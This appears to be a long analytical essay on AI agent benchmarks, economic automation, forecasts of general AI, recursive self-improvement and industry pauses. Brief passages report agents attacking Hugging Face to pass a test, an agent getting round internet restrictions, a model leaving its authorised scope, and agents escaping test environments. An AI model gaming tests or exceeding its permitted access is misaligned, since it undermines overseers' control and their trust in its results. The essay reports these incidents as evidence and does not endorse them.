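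When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its freelance projects. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, or about 38 projects, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put Fable 5's score at 16.1%. The test's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, ranks Fable 5 first and lists no score for Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Because the test has only 240 projects, chance alone could move a score like Fable 5's by four or five percentage points.

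Better harnesses explain some of the rise. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The latest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. But Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software when it scored under 4%, so better models probably account for much of the improvement since then.

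The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold between October 2025 and July 2026. If they kept rising at that rate, the best agent would complete about 58% of the projects by spring 2027 and 91% by the end of that year. This extrapolation is fragile because it uses only two data points, and the remaining projects may be harder than those agents have already completed.

The early failures were often crude. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%, with some overlap. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Fable 5's failures are less obvious. When asked to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape, it produced a convincing picture, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional on closer inspection. GPT-5.5 used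 an image generator to supply an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model of the room was malformed.

These results also limit the use of time horizons, because how long a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI fairly well within software but not across this wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did not fail more often on projects that took people longer. An agent can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it can't reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person does quickly.

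### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval covers a different part of the economy. It tests 44 occupations that people do largely on computers, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to America's gross domestic product. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. One task is to write a price quotation from a maker of medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. Brand and Burnham compare GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and with APEX-Agents, a test of highly paid office work. The table adds Fable 5's score to their comparison.

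| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly design, video, audio and other media | Mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Tasks | 240 real projects | 1,320, written by experts | 480, written by experts |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much that is irrelevant |
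| Judge | People, who compare it with a professional's work | People, who compare it with a professional's work | An AI model with a checklist |
| Best score | 15.8% (July 2026) | 74% (February 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |

GPT-5.2 Pro scored the 74% on GDPval. Judges preferred its work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons, called 14% a tie, and preferred the professional's work in about a quarter. Later models probably do better. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 scored 1,861 points, more than 100 above Fable 5, on a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A 100-point lead on this kind of scale usually means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. But in the original version of Artificial Analysis's test, an AI model judged the work and compared models only with one another, so these points can't be converted into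 a success rate against people.

GDPval's tasks are easier than real office work in that the agent receives complete instructions, works alone and hands in one result. An employee has to find out what her manager really wants, learn which files are out of date and remember company policy. The Remote Labor Index has the same weakness, but it matters less there because freelancers often work from a brief. About 5% of GDPval's tasks also ask for forecasts or analyses of periods now over, so an agent with web access may be able to look up what happened.

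APEX-Agents includes irrelevant folders and duplicate files, and agents scored much lower on it even though its tasks take people only two hours. Its makers also used AI models to make the tasks harder, so clutter is only one possible explanation for the lower scores. Brand and Burnham think high scores on all three tests would mean that people delegate more and spend more of their time checking the results, much as programmers already do. They don't think it would mean that AI could take over whole jobs.

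### Finished and partly finished work

Some headline scores give credit for work that an agent has only partly done. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can use a computer's ordinary programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on the tasks that need no internet connection, compared with 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores include partial credit, and OpenAI lists no human score beside them. If each task had ten steps worth equal credit, an agent that always got seven right would score 70% without finishing any task.

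Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows how large the difference between an agent's score and its pass rate can be. The test has 122 professional tasks with verifiable results, drawn from 55 branches of industry. Its leaderboard lists a pass rate beside a higher score that apparently rewards partly completed work. Astra scores 73.1% but passes only 42.6% of the tasks. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% and passes 45.9%. The gap depends on how a test divides up its tasks, so we can't use it to work out how many OSWorld tasks Astra finishes.

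Partial credit is a reasonable measure for an assistant, because a person can correct the remaining mistakes. For an agent that works without help, the pass rate matters more. If the agent updates nine customer records correctly but overwrites the tenth with the wrong address, the company may be worse off than before.

### Newman's missing agent

In the Second Thoughts essay *GPT-5* (August 2025), technology writer Steve Newman argued that truly agentic AI seemed further away than it had 16 months earlier. He meant a system that can operate independently in the real world and pursue long-term goals flexibly. He accepted that models had improved enormously at coding, research and reasoning, but thought that talk of "coding agents" and "research agents" had drawn attention away from the larger goal.

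One of his examples was Project Vend, in which Anthropic let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, and it quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone had asked for. It also made up a payment account, sold some goods at a loss, let customers talk it into discounts and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly every customer worked for Anthropic, Claude agreed and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The experiment had no human shopkeeper for comparison, but a competent one would not have made most of these mistakes.

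Newman also drew on AI Village, a project that lets several models work toward goals in public. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks failing to set up an online shop. It reported software faults, but its own wrong clicks caused most of the problems. When the models were told to complete as many games as possible in a week, GPT-5 played Minesweeper at about the level of chance. It spent a total of one and a half of its five days writing a score sheet and trying to share it.

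In April 2024, Newman had listed four things agents needed: memory, exploration, robust reasoning and creative insight. By the time of his essay, models could take in much longer inputs, and he allowed that their new reasoning skills might count as advances in exploration and robust reasoning. But the agents were failing for reasons he hadn't listed. For example, they couldn't set priorities, a problem no one had noticed earlier because the models had been too weak to reveal it. He expected each advance to expose another gap, and concluded that robust real-world ability was "still years away".

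Newman's examples are dated because they involve models from 2025. Astra now scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right item on a screen, up from Sol's 76.9%, so wrong clicks are a much smaller problem. Astra can also work out the rules of unfamiliar games. But Newman predicted that developers would solve such narrow problems, so these gains don't refute him. His argument depends on whether new gaps appear after developers close the old ones.

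Newman has since co-written *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which reaches a more specific conclusion than his essay did. It finds that agents can now do the engineering that research requires, but lack some of the judgement. Its 24 authors disagree about how to interpret the agents' failures, so the paper isn't a full statement of Newman's own view. It suggests that the obstacle has changed since 2025, when agents were struggling to share a spreadsheet.

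### Research with no answer key

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Some of the team had written these papers with others and submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the researchers who wrote the papers, having spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

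Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional computing for experiments, and full web access. It also had reviewers, including several outside AI reviewing tools and a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. The original authors scored the papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. The paper on personas got 2, a rejection, and the paper on tables got 1, a strong rejection.

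The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about errors had expected the agents to get stuck in error loops. The agents also didn't fake their results. They started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score.

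The agents failed at deciding what to do next. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Within 14 hours, the other had considered six approaches and rejected them all using small tests on artificial data. With more than 100 hours left, it concluded that no method of the requested kind could work and wrote a paper arguing this. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors whose question it was, called the inference "a huge leap".

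The AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses. Over many rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. They spent less than half of their model-call budget. They also forgot explicit instructions as the work went on, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

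Everitt and colleagues saw something similar in their block-stacking tests, where a model wrote that it should take more measurements but didn't take them. In both cases, the system's output contained the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge had too little effect on what the system did next. A better critic alone won't help an agent that responds to every criticism by adding another caveat.

A second agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, made most of the same mistakes on the question about tables. It managed its budget badly in a different way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. But it found a real dataset to work with, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data.

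Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have favoured their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed them toward negative results. Some members of the core team are also publicly known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. These problems seem unlikely to have caused good papers to be rejected, since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. Newer models are a larger uncertainty, because the study did not include Astra and Anthropic restricts Fable 5's ability to do this kind of research.

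Other evidence suggests that agents still have trouble using what they have learned. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test at Epoch AI in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times. The models could keep notes on what they learned, but they did not improve.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that many things that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. A computer could play good draughts long before a robot could cross a cluttered room. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and seems difficult only because people are bad at it.

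In a podcast from about spring 2025, Erdil and Barnett, both then at Epoch AI, discussed whether the same applies to agency. Ege Erdil thought it did. He thought the ability to carry out plans, adapt them and do simple things competently was much more valuable than mathematics and much harder to automate. Models had gone from hopeless to outstanding at mathematics and competitive programming within five years, but he saw no comparable trend in agency. Claude had read countless guides to the video game Pokémon Red, yet it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave.

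Erdil also argued that ordinary human performance should be harder for machines to match in abilities that vary little between people. Raising chess programs from average club level to world-champion level took roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined. Such a wide gap between people suggests that evolution never optimised anyone for chess. People differ much less in how well they run or handle objects, which suggests that evolution has already pushed those abilities close to a limit.

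Matthew Barnett accepted much of this. He had found that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, got stuck on pages even when a chatbot could have explained how to leave them. He also agreed that AI would affect the economy mainly through ordinary work rather than brilliant scientific research. He and Erdil disagreed about how long the remaining gap would last. Erdil's median estimate was that an AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away. Barnett expected the capabilities needed for very rapid economic growth in 10 to 15 years, possibly sooner. He asked why Erdil didn't make the whole adjustment now if his forecasts kept getting shorter. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias, though he admitted he had underestimated progress in mathematics and the growth of AI companies' revenue.

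Language is a large exception to Erdil's argument from human differences. Nearly every adult speaks fluently, so by his reasoning language should have been among the last things machines learned. Instead, they learned to write fluently early, because developers had an enormous supply of text to train them on. How old an ability is may therefore matter less than how much material there is to learn it from. People rarely write down how they decided to abandon a plan or ignore a distraction, so there is much less material for learning agency. The disagreement is then about whether developers can create enough practice in agency to make up for that.

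Since the podcast, agents have made measurable progress of the kind Erdil said was missing. Success on whole freelance projects rose sixfold in under a year, and time horizons kept doubling. This progress weakens his case for a 30-year wait. His claim about the order in which abilities arrive has held up better, because mathematics is still well ahead.

### Does a general agent need to do physical work?

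None of the tests above includes physical work. The Remote Labor Index leaves it out, and GDPval's makers used an AI model to separate occupations' physical tasks from their digital ones. An employer couldn't infer from perfect scores on all of them whether a robot could fit a kitchen. Barnett suggested assembling IKEA furniture as a benchmark. Most people can do it with little training, but a factory robot that repeats fixed movements can't, because the parts lie in different places every time and each screw has to be handled slightly differently.

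The evidence described so far on robots, such as Gato's block-stacking, is much weaker than the evidence on software. Robots also practice more slowly than coding agents, because a robot can't attempt a job thousands of times an hour unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace physical practice.

An agent could be "truly generalist" in a weaker sense by doing a dozen different kinds of desk work, and only the stronger sense requires physical work. An architect who is paralysed from the neck down can still run a building project by telling others what to do, and few people would deny that she has general intelligence. Someone who says that a general agent is unlikely should state whether manual work counts, because including it makes the claim considerably easier to defend.

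### Excellent at mathematics, poor at floor plans

Fable 5 is much better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI, a competitor with no incentive to overstate the result, reports that Fable 5 scores 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Very few people could solve any of the Tier 4 problems. But the model completes only 15.8% of freelance projects, which thousands of freelancers could do.

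Agents do worse on client projects than on mathematics partly because more has to go right. A mathematics problem has one answer, and a mistake along the way does no harm if the solver notices it. But a client's brief contains many requirements, and missing one can get the work rejected. If a project had 20 independent requirements and an agent met each 91% of the time, it would satisfy them all in only 15% of projects. This can't be the whole explanation, because longer projects presumably have more requirements, yet agents don't fail them more often on the Remote Labor Index.

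The kind of work seems to matter more. Many projects require the agent to look at a building from several angles, listen to a recording or play a game, then notice what is wrong. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that can't check their work this way. Text and code are easier to check because a language model can read them directly.

Training probably widens the gap. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, but no program can yet reliably determine whether a client would accept a floor plan. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models' work matched people's. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, it then reported success rates of 17.9% and 18.8%, two to three times the 6.3% and 8.3% found by human evaluators. It still ranked the models well, but a developer who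 used such a judge to train a model would often reward work that only looks finished.

Some of these weaknesses can disappear quickly. OpenAI reports that its result on a test of reading printed string-quartet scores rose from 0.19 with Sol to 0.84 with Astra, where 1 is perfect. A list of what current agents can't do is therefore a poor guide to what they won't be able to do in 2031. It does show that current agents can score highly in several demanding subjects without being general.

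Whether any system already meets the weakest version of "truly generalist" depends on who picks the fields. In office work with complete instructions, GPT-5.2 Pro's results on GDPval came close to a professional's standard in dozens of occupations. If testers took the fields from the Remote Labor Index, no agent would come close to qualifying. The stronger reading avoids this problem by sampling tasks at random from all skilled work, so a developer couldn't make up for poor drawings with excellent mathematics. Real jobs also mix kinds of work. An agent moving a library could write perfect letters to the removal firms but misread the floor plan and order shelves that don't fit.

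## What could bring a general agent sooner, and what could hold it back?

Developers might take two years or twenty to close the gap between an agent's skill at mathematics and its skill with floor plans. AI that does AI research could speed them up. A shortage of computing power or money could slow them down, and so could the need for a new idea. Companies and governments might also choose to hold back.

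To give a rough sense of how much a change of pace matters, the table shows when the 80% time horizon on software tasks would reach a 2,000-hour working year at different paces, again starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026.

| What happens | Four-month doublings | Seven-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| The pace doubles in January 2027 | March 2028 | May 2029 |
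| The pace halves in January 2029 | November 2029 | July 2034 |
| All progress stops for a year | June 2030 | October 2032 |

The shifts in the projected dates matter more than the dates themselves, because being able to do a year's software work isn't the same as general agency. The same change of pace moves the date much further if progress is slow to begin with.

### AI that does AI research

Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. This loop already exists, but it could still fade out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would sustain itself, meaning that AI alone keeps speeding up progress with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They find that even full automation of research would not guarantee this, because ideas may become harder to find. Their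 condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same capability with less computing. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, which combines people, experiments and AI labour. Effort has had to grow as fast as efficiency to keep the pace steady, so the first number is about 1.

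Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself only if that gain doubles research effort with no extra people or chips, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by about half, and each round of improvement takes longer than the last.

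In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam places the loop further from the threshold and thinks it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach it. The result from Cunningham and colleagues depends heavily on how accurately engineers judge their own productivity. If the true gain were between 1.3 and 1.6 times instead of four, their method would give about the same range as Naam's.

Both estimates are from September 2026. That month, an Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and the company found no sustained doubling of its pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher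 a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that anyone expecting a long wait should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% is about half that threshold, but it measures work that AI leads under supervision, which is less than automating it.

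In November, METR found that Anthropic was progressing at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of pace with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

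Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model is about 4.5 index points better, these estimates would put the loop at the threshold. But the estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and a person can do her own tasks 12 times faster without the company learning 12 times as much. METR had also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

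Experiments could also limit the speed-up. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, an infinitely fast AI researcher can at most double its pace. More intelligent researchers may need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how far intelligence can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the next year, but thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

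Some gains also have a ceiling. If the code that runs a network uses half of what the chips can do, AI can at most double the code's speed. Such improvements could produce a spurt that looks like the start of a runaway loop.

Progress towards a general agent also depends on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could become much faster at optimising code while its floor plans improve no faster than before. METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, so it is mostly evidence about narrow capabilities.

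If a doubling of pace lasted and spread to other kinds of work, the date would come 15 to 29 months sooner, judging by the table. The four-month doubling time may already include part of that gain, because it comes from recent data.

### Compute and money

The computing power that developers use to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. If training grew 4.5-fold a year and capacity kept growing at its current rate, the largest training run would need almost five times its present share of the world's capacity after five years. Companies can move chips from experiments to training, but once they have no more experiments to cut, training can't grow faster than the supply of chips.

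Electricity supply, memory production and local opposition limit how fast computing capacity can grow. Five more years of 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply capacity by about 390. Even if chips by then needed only a tenth of the electricity for the same work, data centres would draw about 39 times as much power as they do now. Power stations and grid connections take years to build. AI chips also need very fast memory, which only a few companies make, and new memory factories take years to build too. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

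Money may be the first constraint. A $100 billion budget that tripled every year would pass $24 trillion after five years, most of what the United States produces in a year. This is the simplest argument that growth in computing has to slow around 2030, whatever happens to the technology. Better AI brings in revenue to pay for more chips, and AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but investors still supply most of the money and could lose patience well before then. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Garicano and Imas find that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before.

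In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated the effect of slower growth in compute. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's forecasts of its spending on compute, they found that agents would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than the trend implies.

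Seven years would put a general agent well outside the five-year window, but the estimate dates from 2025, and horizons have grown quickly since. A later slowdown would cause a shorter delay, because less growth would remain. If the pace halves in January 2029, the delay in the table is five months if the horizon has been doubling every four months, and almost three years if it has been doubling every seven.

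Their model also leaves no room for AI that finds better algorithms without more chips. Whether such algorithms would help much is a separate dispute. Research by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, shows that past improvements in algorithms have paid off mainly at large scale. In an extreme version,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing used in training. With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. The real pattern is less extreme. To the extent that it holds, though, automated researchers would soon need more chips to benefit from their own discoveries.

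In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes a wider loop in which AI could eventually automate chip factories, the machines inside them and the supply of raw materials. She expects this to happen perhaps a year or two after AI beats the best human experts at every job they can do remotely. That would be too late to speed up the arrival of the first agent that can do any desk job, but it could bring forward one that also has to do manual work.

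### Missing ideas

More chips won't help if current methods can't produce a general agent. For a March 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Among respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence.

People often quote this as a forecast, but the question was about a method and had no date attached. The 76% is the share of respondents who thought the method would probably fail, not their estimate of the chance of failure.

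Since then, agents have improved greatly at long software tasks, unfamiliar games and whole freelance projects. Survey respondents who expected progress to stall soon were wrong.

It is harder to say whether the majority was wrong about scaling, because the approaches that were current in early 2025 have since changed. Developers have expanded training on tasks with checkable answers and built harnesses that keep better records. Sceptics can call these changes new ideas, and so evidence that scaling alone was not enough, while optimists can call them ordinary engineering on the same kind of network. New ideas are most plausibly needed for the weaknesses that remain, such as those in lasting learning and in judgement where feedback is slow or vague.

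Needing even one new invention can greatly lower the probability of a general agent within five years. Suppose a forecaster gives a general agent a 60% chance by the end of 2031 if current methods are enough. She then decides that it also needs an invention that has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that the invention arrives within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so her forecast falls to about 25%. If developers need a year to build the invention into a working system, it has to arrive within four years, and her forecast falls to about 21%.

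If she thinks there is an even chance that an invention is necessary, her forecast is halfway between 60% and 21%, or about 40%. AI could also help to find the invention. If automated research doubled the pace of the search, the chance of finding it within five years would rise from 41% to 65%.

That last step assumes AI can find new ideas as well as carry out old ones. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now thinks it can, though he had earlier seen the lack of continual learning as a reason to expect a long wait. He was impressed by how quickly models went from failing at four-digit sums to, in his account, solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, contains many results that a very persistent and capable worker could reach.

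The comparison works best where a result is easy to check. A proof can be checked for validity, and a program can measure whether a change to an algorithm saves computing. Measuring whether a change makes an agent learn better over six months in a job takes longer. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at this sort of judgement. But Cunningham and colleagues allow that a system built to raise benchmark scores might happen to find an algorithm that learns from very little data and updates its weights while in use. That would turn narrow progress into broad progress, and could supply the missing idea within five years.

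### Deliberate restraint

AI companies paused training or delayed releases several times in 2026, mostly after their own agents had misbehaved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after the attack on Hugging Face, and a hold on the company's largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes pauses of several weeks in its riskier training. In September, OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after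 internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, writes in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to help them pace progress.

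On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It had also put new frontier releases on hold until it could detect misuse better. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes him at length, reports these details. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now bars its use in research on future models for the first 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

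The effect of such a rule would depend on how quickly new models arrive. METR found that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or about one every six weeks. With a 90-day wait, Anthropic's researchers would often be working with a model two generations old. Research would continue, but improvements in AI would take longer to speed it up.

No pause so far has been long enough to matter much by itself. If the horizon doubles every four months, progress would have to halt completely for about two and a half years to push the June 2029 date past the end of 2031. If it doubles every seven months, a ten-week halt would be enough to push the date past the end of 2031.

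A halt by one company would delay general agents less than a halt by all of them. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If one American company stopped, general agents would probably arrive a few months later at most. Chinese developers might catch up within a year if all the American companies stopped, unless they depend on American advances to keep their pace. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that Anthropic is itself racing toward superintelligence, which pushes its competitors to race too.

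Only binding rules would reliably cause a long delay, and none yet limits the pace of development in the United States. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September, but it is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers safety plans and incident reporting but not the speed of development. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan puts too much trust in the regulator and that only rich incumbents could afford to comply. A disaster could quickly increase political support for binding rules, and so could a few more years of agents escaping their test environments.

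### Not possible, not built or not released

A general agent could fail to appear by the end of 2031 for three reasons. Building one might be impossible with the methods and chips of the time. Developers might know how to build one but lack the permission, money or will. Or a company might build one and keep it to itself.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a general agent will be technically possible by 2031 at 60%, the chance that someone then builds it at 85%, and the chance that the builder lets outsiders test it at 80%. The chance of a public arrival is 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.8, or about 41%. She could expect the technology to be ready and still think a public arrival is less likely than not. The lack of a public arrival would support people who say that current methods are a dead end only if the agent had not been technically possible.

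The gap between building and releasing models already affects the evidence, since the acceleration METR found at Anthropic shows up mainly in models that the public can't use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds, but outsiders read this only in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies still decide how much access groups like METR get. If a company had a general agent in 2031 and chose not to show it, forecasters might have to judge whether general agents had arrived without knowing about it.

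## What do forecasters expect by the end of 2031, and how have such forecasts fared?

Published dates for human-level AI run from the end of 2026 to 2098, and much of that range comes from people forecasting different events. One large survey of AI researchers asks when machines could do every human task, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Another group asks a panel of experts when most of them will agree that AGI exists. A general agent that its maker kept secret would count in the first forecast but not in the second, because the panel wouldn't know about it.

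### Current forecasts

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the fourth survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading outlets in 2023, and analysed 1,580 of the replies.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes tasks such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. In the latest round of the survey, respondents as a group gave an even chance of reaching this point by 2042.

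The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It defines AGI as an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the date of that agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

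Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. In July 2026, the site's list of questions showed median dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for "general AI". The first requires a single system to pass a conversation test, do well on language puzzles and a school maths exam, and learn an Atari game. The second requires a system to survive a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car from instructions.

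According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a full set of dates for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects the views of several well-known researchers. The last column of the table gives the closest of the six versions of the claim.

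| Forecast | When and who | Result | Closest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024, 1,580 researchers | 50% by 2042 | Sustained agency, nearly any task |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026, experts and superforecasters | 80% before 2100; if so, medians of 2050 and 2047 | Sustained agency, nearly any task except manual work |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters | Median August 2028 | Minimal agency, many kinds of task |
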